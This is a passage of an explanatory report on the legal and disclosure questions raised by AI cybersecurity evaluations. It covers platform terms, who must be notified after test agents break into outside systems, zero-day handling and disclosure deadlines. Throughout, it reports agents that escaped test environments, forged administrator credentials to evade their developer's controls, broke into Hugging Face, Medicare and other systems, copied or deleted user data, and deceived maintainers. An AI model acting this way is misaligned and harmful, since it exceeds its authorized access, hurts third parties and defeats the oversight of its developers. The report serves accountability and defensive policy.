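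Good assessment design creates further conflicts. To compare five models fairly, an evaluator would run each on the same target, probably several times. The company would get many times the traffic, and after the first success the evaluator would be looking for a flaw it already knew about. Holding back the report until the last model had finished could break Intigriti's rule that members should normally report a flaw on a live target within 48 hours. Evaluators also want to know how far an agent can go after breaking in, but Intigriti requires testers to stop and report as soon as they get into a restricted area.

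Using the platform's verdicts to score a model may also breach the platform's terms. Bugcrowd traced part of its surge in reports to security firms that sent weak reports from multiple accounts and used the triage decisions to train AI systems, which breaches its terms. HackerOne's commercial terms prohibit companies from copying or analyzing data obtained through the platform, including to train or improve models, unless HackerOne or the program expressly permits it. The word "analyze" is broad enough to cover tabulating which reports the triage staff accepted, even if the evaluator is only measuring a model and not training it.

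The same terms also bar a company from putting confidential information obtained from the platform into a third party's AI tools without permission. The target list of a private program (one open only to invited testers) is confidential. A testing firm that pastes the list into a prompt for another company's model could therefore break the terms before the agent sends its first request.

An evaluator that wants to run such an experiment should ask the target company for written permission that mentions measurement, the number of runs and the expected traffic. The evaluator should also ask the platform if the platform's data will be part of the scoring.

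### Publishing the results

HackerOne requires the program's explicit approval before anyone publishes details of a vulnerability, even if the program rejected the report. A commercial member also needs a customer's written approval to use the customer's name or publicize that it took part in the customer's program. A firm would therefore need approval even to report a failure, such as "our agent spent a week on this bank and found nothing," because the statement reveals that the firm took part.

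Totals of findings are easier to publish on HackerOne than on Intigriti or Bugcrowd. XBOW published a count of its reports and critical findings without identifying any customer, and HackerOne repeated it. Intigriti requires members to get approval from both Intigriti and the company before disclosing any information about a submission, including the vulnerability type and reward size. Bugcrowd treats submissions as the program owner's confidential information by default, and its terms transfer members' rights in their test results to Bugcrowd. On either platform, publishing even a chart of the types of flaws a model found could require consent.

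The penalties matter to a firm that depends on these platforms. HackerOne gives a final warning for a first uncoordinated disclosure and a permanent ban for a second. Under Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards*, one unauthorized disclosure earns four points, which is enough for a temporary suspension, and a fifth point leads to a ban.

An evaluator that follows all these rules may publish a score that outsiders can't check, because the targets, the flaws and the agent's logs must all stay private. At curl, by contrast, Stenberg wants every report, including the wrong ones, made public once the team has dealt with it. An evaluator can also test curl on its own machine. Readers could then check the model's findings, including its false reports, against the project's replies.

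## Who must be told after a test agent enters someone else's system?

No general rule in US or EU law requires an evaluator to tell an operator that a test agent broke into its system. Most notification duties fall on the organization whose system the agent entered, which may not know about the intrusion. Newer AI laws require model developers to report some incidents, but only to regulators, and the US laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and disasters.

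| Audience | Evaluator's duty | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | None in general, though a contract or negligence law may create one | — |
| People whose data the agent read | Usually none | Yes, if the data and the risk meet legal thresholds |
| Regulators | Developers of the largest models report certain incidents | Yes, for many personal-data breaches and, in some sectors, serious cyber incidents |
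| The public | None in general | Companies listed in the US disclose material incidents |

### The operator

In a consented test, the contract normally specifies when the evaluator must notify the operator. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a firm that handles personal data on an operator's behalf to report any breach to the operator without undue delay. Neither rule applies after unplanned contact with an outside system, because the evaluator has no contract with that system's operator and isn't working for it.

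Under American negligence law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm generally has to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if the original conduct was blameless. An evaluator whose agent left a way into a hospital's network would therefore find it hard to justify not telling the hospital. The duty is much less certain when the risk is only to data or money.

Evaluators also have a selfish reason to tell the victim. If a criminal later uses the opening the agent made, the victim can argue that a warning would have prevented the damage. Staying silent may also extend the time in which evaluators can be sued, since the two-year limit for suing under the CFAA can run from the day the victim discovers the damage.

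### People whose data the agent read

Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach includes unauthorized access to personal data and its loss, alteration or destruction. The controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches.

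The system's operator is normally the data controller. An evaluator might become a controller of any data its agent copies, but it could argue that it never decided to collect that data.

Anthropic's most damaging case shows how an operator's duty to report a breach can depend on when the evaluator tells it. In a later alignment assessment of its incidents, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded the victim company's user data in bulk and deleted records. If the company was subject to the GDPR and first learned of the break-in when Anthropic contacted it on July 27, its 72-hour reporting period began only then, months after the break-in, and ended on July 30.

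American states have their own breach laws, which also put the main duty on the business that owns the data. California's law applies when someone acquires a person's name with sensitive details such as a Social Security number or medical information, or when they acquire a username with its password. Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days from discovering the breach to notify the people affected. A stolen list of names and purchases could be a breach under the GDPR but require no notice in California.

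The Hugging Face attack falls near the minimum that either law covers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the assessment, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Searches can be personal data in the EU if someone can link them to a person, but they wouldn't normally trigger California's law. OpenAI also reports that one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If those rows described people, the risk to those people would be greater because anyone could have read the data.

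### California and New York

California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, which take the most computing power to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

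The law's definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for such a risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
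- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke that behavior don't count.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but nobody has reported a death or injury, so the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply. The deception clause fits better. The agents forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, and the assessment was meant to measure attacks on assigned programs rather than on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could answer that the agents deceived a package server, not the company, and that the attack didn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. The second argument is hard to make because OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" in its own report.

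The other cases fall further outside the definition. Anthropic's models went through an open connection, so they had no control to subvert. AISI's agent deceived open-source maintainers, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. In the Medicare case, an agent exploited a flaw in a government website and apparently hurt nobody.

SB 53 makes the model's developer responsible for reporting even if someone else runs the test, because the law covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" the developer's models. AISI and Irregular have no duty to report under this law unless they develop frontier models themselves. A developer that relies on outside evaluators therefore needs a contract that requires the evaluators to notify it of incidents promptly.

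New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late for the events of 2026. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which describes a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is shorter than California's 15 days, but if a developer spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies, the 72 hours may not begin until the end of that month.

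The law firm Wiley writes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act's final version aligns some key definitions with California's. New York's reporting rules will therefore probably fail to cover much the same intrusions as California's.

### The EU's wider definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover a break-in that exposes personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

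The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta refused. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 25, and Anthropic would have had to report its first three incidents by July 29.

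A developer could still contest the duty. The code is voluntary, and the Act's own definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a break-in that caused none of the listed harms might not count. The Act also excludes research and testing on models not yet on the EU market. This exclusion might cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, but the argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the same attack.

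Operators of the affected systems have separate reporting duties. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organizations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In the United States, a listed company must publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Neither rule covers minor intrusions or places any duty on the evaluator whose agent broke in.

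### How long notice took

| Case | Intrusion | Evaluator found it | Operator heard from the evaluator | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 27; one organization later | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Date not published | September |
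| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | Before AISI's report; date not published | Early August |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |

Anthropic was slow to detect its break-ins, but it notified the victims it could reach within three days of discovering each break-in. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took about seven months to find. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records that staff discovered only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

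In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the break-in and another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

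OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email described a "security vulnerability", and staff began by checking whether it was real. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about the incident for nine days. An evaluator in this position should send an incident notice to the operator's security chief and label it as an intrusion, even if it also reports the flaw through the usual channel.

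By October, OpenAI was monitoring training in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

AISI found its problem fastest, but it had to reach people who use GitHub under account names. It worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted and remove what the agents had left behind.

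### What a useful notice contains

The victim needs enough detail to find the intrusion in its own records. A good notice gives the start and end times with their time zone, the network addresses the traffic came from, and the accounts and credentials the agent used. It lists what the agent read, copied, changed or deleted, and anything it left behind, such as new accounts or scheduled programs. It also explains how the agent got in, whether copies of the data still exist, and whom to call. The evaluator should send passwords and exploit code separately, over a secure channel.

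Matching details let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents stored their files.

The first notice can be incomplete. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it or whether they had reached customer data. It still told users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, which users could do without knowing who the attacker was.

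A report to a regulator doesn't replace notice to the victim. California asks for such a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A victim couldn't search its logs with that information alone.

### Why evaluators must keep the logs

Victims that haven't noticed a break-in, like those Anthropic contacted, may no longer have their own logs by the time they're told. The evaluator may then hold the only full record. The evaluator also needs the logs to correct its own account. Anthropic didn't mention in its July post that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and disclosed this only in its later assessment.

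American law requires parties to preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect litigation. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can order remedies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records, the records can't be recovered, and the loss harms the other side. The harshest penalties require intent to deprive the other side of the information, as Robinson (2026) explains in an article on the incidents. An evaluator that finds a break-in should therefore suspend automatic deletion without waiting to learn whether anyone will sue. It should also copy the logs to a place its agents can't reach, and save copies of the agents' files on outside services before removing those files.

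Lawyers have reasons to restrict who sees this material, since the logs may contain working exploits, passwords and other victims' data, and a careless email can become evidence in court. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation so that legal privilege protects the analysis. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were hired to assist its lawyers.

Privilege covers legal advice and work prepared for litigation, but not ordinary logs, and it may not protect even an expert's report. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. An evaluator can keep its lawyers' memos private and still give each victim the log entries about that victim's systems, with other victims' details removed.

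Regulators may want much more than a company has disclosed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### Public or confidential reports?

At the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, METR president Chris Painter urged the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter cited the Hugging Face attack as a case where more transparency could help others learn. Several senators backed more public reporting and treated the attack as a warning about relying on companies to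 regulate themselves.

The events of July support Painter. OpenAI's public account prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found its own break-ins. A confidential report to a regulator would not have prompted that search unless the regulator had warned other developers. The case for making such reports mandatory is that companies otherwise choose what to reveal. Google, for example, confirmed its intrusions only after a newspaper asked. OpenAI has told Australian lawmakers it would support mandatory disclosure.

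Confidential reporting gives victims time to fix a vulnerability before the public learns about it. It may also encourage companies to be candid. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, which could lead another company's lawyers to conclude that their client should count fewer incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, although the state can share them with other agencies and the legislature.

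The danger to victims justifies withholding their names and technical details until their systems are fixed, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole incident secret. It is harder to protect developers who report frankly, because a public report can always help someone sue. Developers could promptly file a confidential report and publish an account later, without naming victims that want to stay anonymous. That account would need to explain how the agent got out of the test environment and which safeguards failed, so that other evaluators could check for the same fault.

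California will publish much less than that. Starting January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, combined information about critical safety incidents, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report covers only incidents that meet SB 53's definition, so it could leave out every break-in of 2026.

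## How should a zero-day found during an assessment be handled?

An evaluator whose agent finds a zero-day should confirm it, restrict access to the exploit, and privately report the flaw to the people who can fix it. The same steps apply when a human finds a flaw, but a model can produce more claims in a week than maintainers can read. AI assessments also create a conflict of interest, because an unfixed flaw is useful for testing models.

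### The standards and CERT/CC's guide

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. According to ISO (2018), ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps between them. ISO confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 but has marked it for revision. Evaluators need other guidance for their own side of the process.

Guidance on handling a zero-day usually comes from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adapts the ISO/IEC 30111 process and assigns tasks to the finder, the reporter, the vendor, the coordinator and the deployer, who installs the fix. An evaluator is usually both finder and reporter. CERT/CC says it knows of no requirement that finders report flaws directly to vendors, so handling depends largely on each evaluator's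 own policy.

### From a claim to a report

If an agent claims that it can take over an open-source video player by giving it a damaged file, the evaluator should first reproduce the result on a clean machine with the latest release. A crash isn't enough, because many crashes come from bugs that an attacker couldn't use. The evaluator also has to check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and whether the project tries to defend against that kind of attack. VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, counted three false positives, one bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and one real vulnerability in one group of findings from Anthropic's Mythos models.

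Next, the evaluator removes duplicates. Ten crashes may have one cause, and someone else may already have reported the flaw. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Some maintainers had therefore probably received two reports of the same flaw.

Severity determines which flaws people fix first, and models tend to overrate it. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticizes the company for publishing ratings without the factors behind them, such as whether an attacker needs a login. An evaluator should send its reasons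 with its rating so that the maintainer can check them.

The evaluator then needs a private contact, such as a security email address or GitHub's private reporting form. A public bug tracker would show the flaw to attackers. If the evaluator can't find a contact, it can publish the flaw or ask a coordinator to keep looking, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

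### From a report to a fix

The vendor or maintainer confirms the flaw and decides how to repair it, but the evaluator can help by proposing a patch. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe two checks for a patch written by a model. One tool tests whether the original flaw can still be triggered, and another runs the program's existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything. They advise maintainers to review even a patch that passes both checks as closely as code from any other outside contributor.

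A CVE number is the flaw's identifier in a public catalog, so vendors and defenders can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Some vendors can assign their own numbers. When CERT/CC coordinates a case, it assigns the number if the vendor can't. It also usually shares a draft notice with the vendor and reporter one or two weeks before publication.

The advisory should identify the affected products and tell users how to protect themselves. Anthropic generally waits before publishing full technical details, even when a patch is available, because users still have to install the patch and attackers can study it to work out the flaw.

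### When an outside coordinator steps in

CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists several situations in which a reporter or vendor may want outside help: the reporter is inexperienced or short of time, the two sides disagree, many vendors share the flaw, or the flaw threatens major infrastructure. If several companies have implemented a protocol separately, each may have to fix its own product. If they all use the same library, its maintainer can write one fix, but every company still has to update.

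CERT/CC checks each report and may decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it takes the case, it contacts the vendor, plans a publication date and helps notify other affected companies. Involving more companies increases the risk of a leak. CERT/CC has the final say over its own notice, but the reporter can still publish independently.

Anthropic currently aims to contact a coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded within 30 days. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will shorten that to 15 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Coordinators can help when maintainers don't respond, but they also have limited staff and couldn't take over thousands of reports.

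### What the developers' policies require

The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A human researcher has "generally" confirmed the finding | A security engineer reviews every machine-found report before release |
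| Labeling | Reports clearly label findings from AI | Credits its Aardvark security research program; may name the system or agent |
| Suggested patch | Included if Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce one | No rule |
| Pacing | Tries to agree on a pace before sending one project a large volume | No rule; aims for "high scale, low friction" |
| Closed-source software | Covered only if Anthropic has authorization to research it | Covered, with no stated authorization condition |

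Anthropic's rules on patches and pacing are more useful to an overworked maintainer, while OpenAI makes a firmer promise of human review. OpenAI says its policy creates no contract and reserves the right to depart from it. Anthropic also keeps plenty of discretion through phrases such as "we aim to" and "we would generally."

The difference over closed-source software matters when an agent finds a flaw by accident. OpenAI's policy expressly covers discoveries from internal use, such as the Artifactory flaw that its agents found in June. Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly cover such a flaw if the vendor never authorized the research, although Anthropic could still choose to report it. OpenAI's policy has no authorization condition, but software licenses and copyright law still limit what OpenAI may research.

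OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether the company uses the affected software. An evaluator should make the same check before another run, because an agent might use the flaw to escape, as OpenAI's agents did with other Artifactory flaws in July.

Big Sleep, an agent developed by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, follows a similar process. In October 2024, it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. When Google announced 20 more findings in August 2025, it said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert checked reports before Google sent them. Google also credits Big Sleep by name.

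Expert review didn't prevent complaints about Big Sleep's reports. Later in 2025, the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a video-processing program, objected to a report about code for playing video from a 1990s game. They complained that a wealthy company was finding flaws in their work and leaving the volunteers to write the fixes. A suggested patch would have addressed part of that complaint, though the volunteers would still have had to review it.

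### Mozilla's agreement to take reports in bulk

Anthropic began working on Mozilla's Firefox browser to build a harder assessment than CyberGym, which Claude Opus 4.5 had almost solved. It collected old Firefox flaws and tested whether its models could reproduce them. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced many, but some might have been in its training data, so Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

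Claude reported a zero-day in Mozilla's browser after 20 minutes. Three researchers confirmed it, and the team sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla contacted the team, discussed how each side worked, and encouraged the team to submit everything in bulk, even crashes whose security effects were uncertain.

Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, which led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. About four in five reports therefore didn't become a confirmed vulnerability, which is close to the proportion among the reports that wore down curl's volunteers. Unlike curl, Mozilla had asked for the reports, had staff to sort them, and told Anthropic which kinds were worth sending. Its engineers particularly valued small test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches.

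### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Few projects can handle reports the way Mozilla did. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard showing how many open-source findings get through each stage. These were its figures on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Examined by an outside security firm |
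| Validated | 6,009 | Judged real by a firm, including known flaws and ones maintainers may not fix |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | Anthropic knows of a fix that followed its report |

An outside firm reviewed only 1,862 of the disclosed findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, nearly two-thirds of the total, directly and warns that they may include false positives, though it may have checked some of them itself. In May, it described such reports as ones maintainers had requested, but its November dashboard lists requests as only one reason for sending them.

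The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That rate may not apply to the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings it considers most serious. A maintainer may also later disagree with the firms' judgment.

About 12% of the disclosed flaws had a known patch, up from 6% in May, when the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures (figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). But the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, some may be wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

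Even a correct report takes time to handle. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He suggested that a report might take two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. At that rate, Anthropic's 5,087 disclosures would take roughly 10,000 to 41,000 hours. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures.

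Slowing down leaves more known flaws unreported. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its existing pace. The backlog grew between May and November, as Anthropic's candidate count rose by almost 15,000 and its disclosures by about 3,500. Garrity also notes that another company, AISLE, found an OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Criminals could find the same flaws without telling anyone.

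Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The dashboard's ledger partly addresses this objection. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a long code calculated from the finding's details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether they were changed. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious, and readers can't check the details until Anthropic releases them.

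### Keeping a flaw as a test item

Older tests no longer distinguish between strong models. Mythos Preview scored close to 100% on existing cyber tests, so Anthropic asked it to find serious unknown flaws in fully patched systems, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). An evaluator may therefore be tempted to delay reporting a flaw and keep it as a test. A secret flaw is especially useful for this because no model can have read about it.

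Keeping a zero-day secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. An evaluator can't be sure that even a short delay is harmless, because it can't verify that nobody else knows about the flaw. Anthropic says that if one model can find a bug, it is increasingly likely that another model will find it too, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

After reporting the flaw, the evaluator can also keep testing models on it by running the vulnerable version on its own isolated machine, even once the vendor has fixed the public one. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude the Firefox flaws they had already sent to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits. In several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, Claude succeeded with two flaws. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's normal protections.

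The item loses some value after publication because later models may learn about it in training. It can still show whether a model can turn a public flaw into an attack. According to its research blog, Anthropic ran such tests in June 2026 on N-days, which are publicly known flaws that some users haven't yet patched.

Evaluators should therefore commit before an assessment never to delay reporting a flaw in order to keep it as a test item. Anthropic's policy comes close to this commitment, as the company aims to notify vendors "as soon as possible." OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for the first report, and neither policy mentions test items. Government testing bodies may have another reason to withhold a flaw, which raises separate questions about who decides.

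### Working exploits in the test logs

An agent's transcript can reveal a zero-day as fully as a finished exploit. It may contain the damaged file, the commands that worked and the agent's explanation of why they worked. Evaluators often want to share transcripts with the model's developer, outside reviewers or other researchers, any of whom could then repeat the attack.

The evaluator should keep the full transcript, because the maintainer may have questions about it. It should put the transcript in a restricted store, record who opens it, and give most readers a copy without the exploit. Other test agents shouldn't be able to reach the store, since they could pass the exploit around as OpenAI's agents passed files in July.

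The company hosting the model may also hold a copy of the zero-day. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program generally requires the company to retain users' data to look for misuse, according to Help Net Security. Some organizations can use the program without retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Otherwise, a security firm's zero-days may remain in Anthropic's records after the firm has deleted its own copies.

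That makes the developer an attractive target. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, pointed out that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. An attacker could therefore gain more from stealing a developer's logs than from stealing one vendor's list of unfixed flaws.

### Confidentiality among partners

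Confidentiality agreements keep unfixed flaws secret, but they can also stop a warning from reaching people who need it. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, partners' findings stayed within the program or went to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. If a partner bank had found a flaw in an open-source library that other banks also used, it could have repaired its own systems but would have had to rely on Anthropic to warn anyone else.

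Anthropic said it had never imposed a specific nondisclosure agreement for Glasswing, and that partners had asked for the confidentiality terms in their contracts. According to Techzine, the partners worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. That is a good reason to keep a bank's name and network details private, but it doesn't justify withholding a flaw in a shared library from the library's maintainers.

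In May, Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share their findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed normal disclosure practice. As reported, the new terms didn't require them to share. The roughly 50 organizations in the program still learned what Mythos could find before most others did.

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by excluding reports to vendors, maintainers and coordinators from its confidentiality agreements. The contract should also specify who will send the report. Otherwise, the evaluator and the partner may each assume that the other has sent it.

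## How long should a flaw stay private before it is published?

For a well-documented flaw in software that someone actively maintains, 30 days is probably long enough. Anthropic will allow that long for the serious flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, and Google's Project Zero will adopt the same period a year later. Both used to allow 90 days. A 30-day limit makes less sense when a maintainer receives dozens of reports at once, or when the people who run the software can't install a fix for months. Finders set these deadlines themselves, and any legal duty to report a flaw to a government applies separately.

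### What a deadline does

A finder can give the vendor a disclosure deadline, a date on which the finder will publish the flaw even if no fix exists. The vendor then has a reason to hurry, because its customers will find out how long the fix took. The risk is that attackers will learn about an unfixed flaw on the same day.

Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. After the team introduced its 90-day deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025, of 2,131 flaws, Project Zero had published only 95 without a patch.

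The team also argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers, because a typical report covered only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the remaining work and the number of unfixed flaws is no longer small.

### The older periods

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero has changed its rules several times. In a 2020 trial called Full 90, it published each flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor had fixed it in the first week.

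Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero was replacing its earlier rule with a policy known as *90+30*. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. A vendor that needed slightly longer to release a patch could request a 14-day grace period. The extra 30 days gave users time to install the patch, which could take days or weeks in a complex corporate network, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021).

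### The changes of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero went back to a single disclosure date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Anthropic announced its own changes three days later.

| Rule | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 30 days (previously 90) | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 |
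| Other flaws | 45 days (previously 90) | Same as for critical flaws |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Google's separate policy, with a 7-day deadline |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress | None, except on rare occasions for hardware |
| No reply from the maintainer | Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days (previously 30) | Deadline unchanged |
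| Full details of a patched flaw | 30 days after the patch (previously 45) | On the original deadline |

Project Zero's reasons for a fixed 90-day deadline are partly administrative. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team often argued with vendors about whether a flaw counted as fixed. It no longer has time for those arguments, and a fixed date lets it publish without settling them.

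Anthropic leaves more room for negotiation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it will agree on a longer timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days.

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a publication date, because a flaw's severity affects the damage an attack would do but not the chance that attackers will find it. That is true, but a vendor with too few engineers still has to decide which flaw to fix first. Ignoring severity has little downside for Project Zero because it tries to report only serious flaws.

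OpenAI doesn't commit to strict publication timelines. It usually waits for the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if it can't reach the vendor, or if the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. A struggling volunteer maintainer may welcome this flexibility, but it gives a slow company less reason to hurry than a fixed deadline would.

### A flaw reported on January 4, 2027

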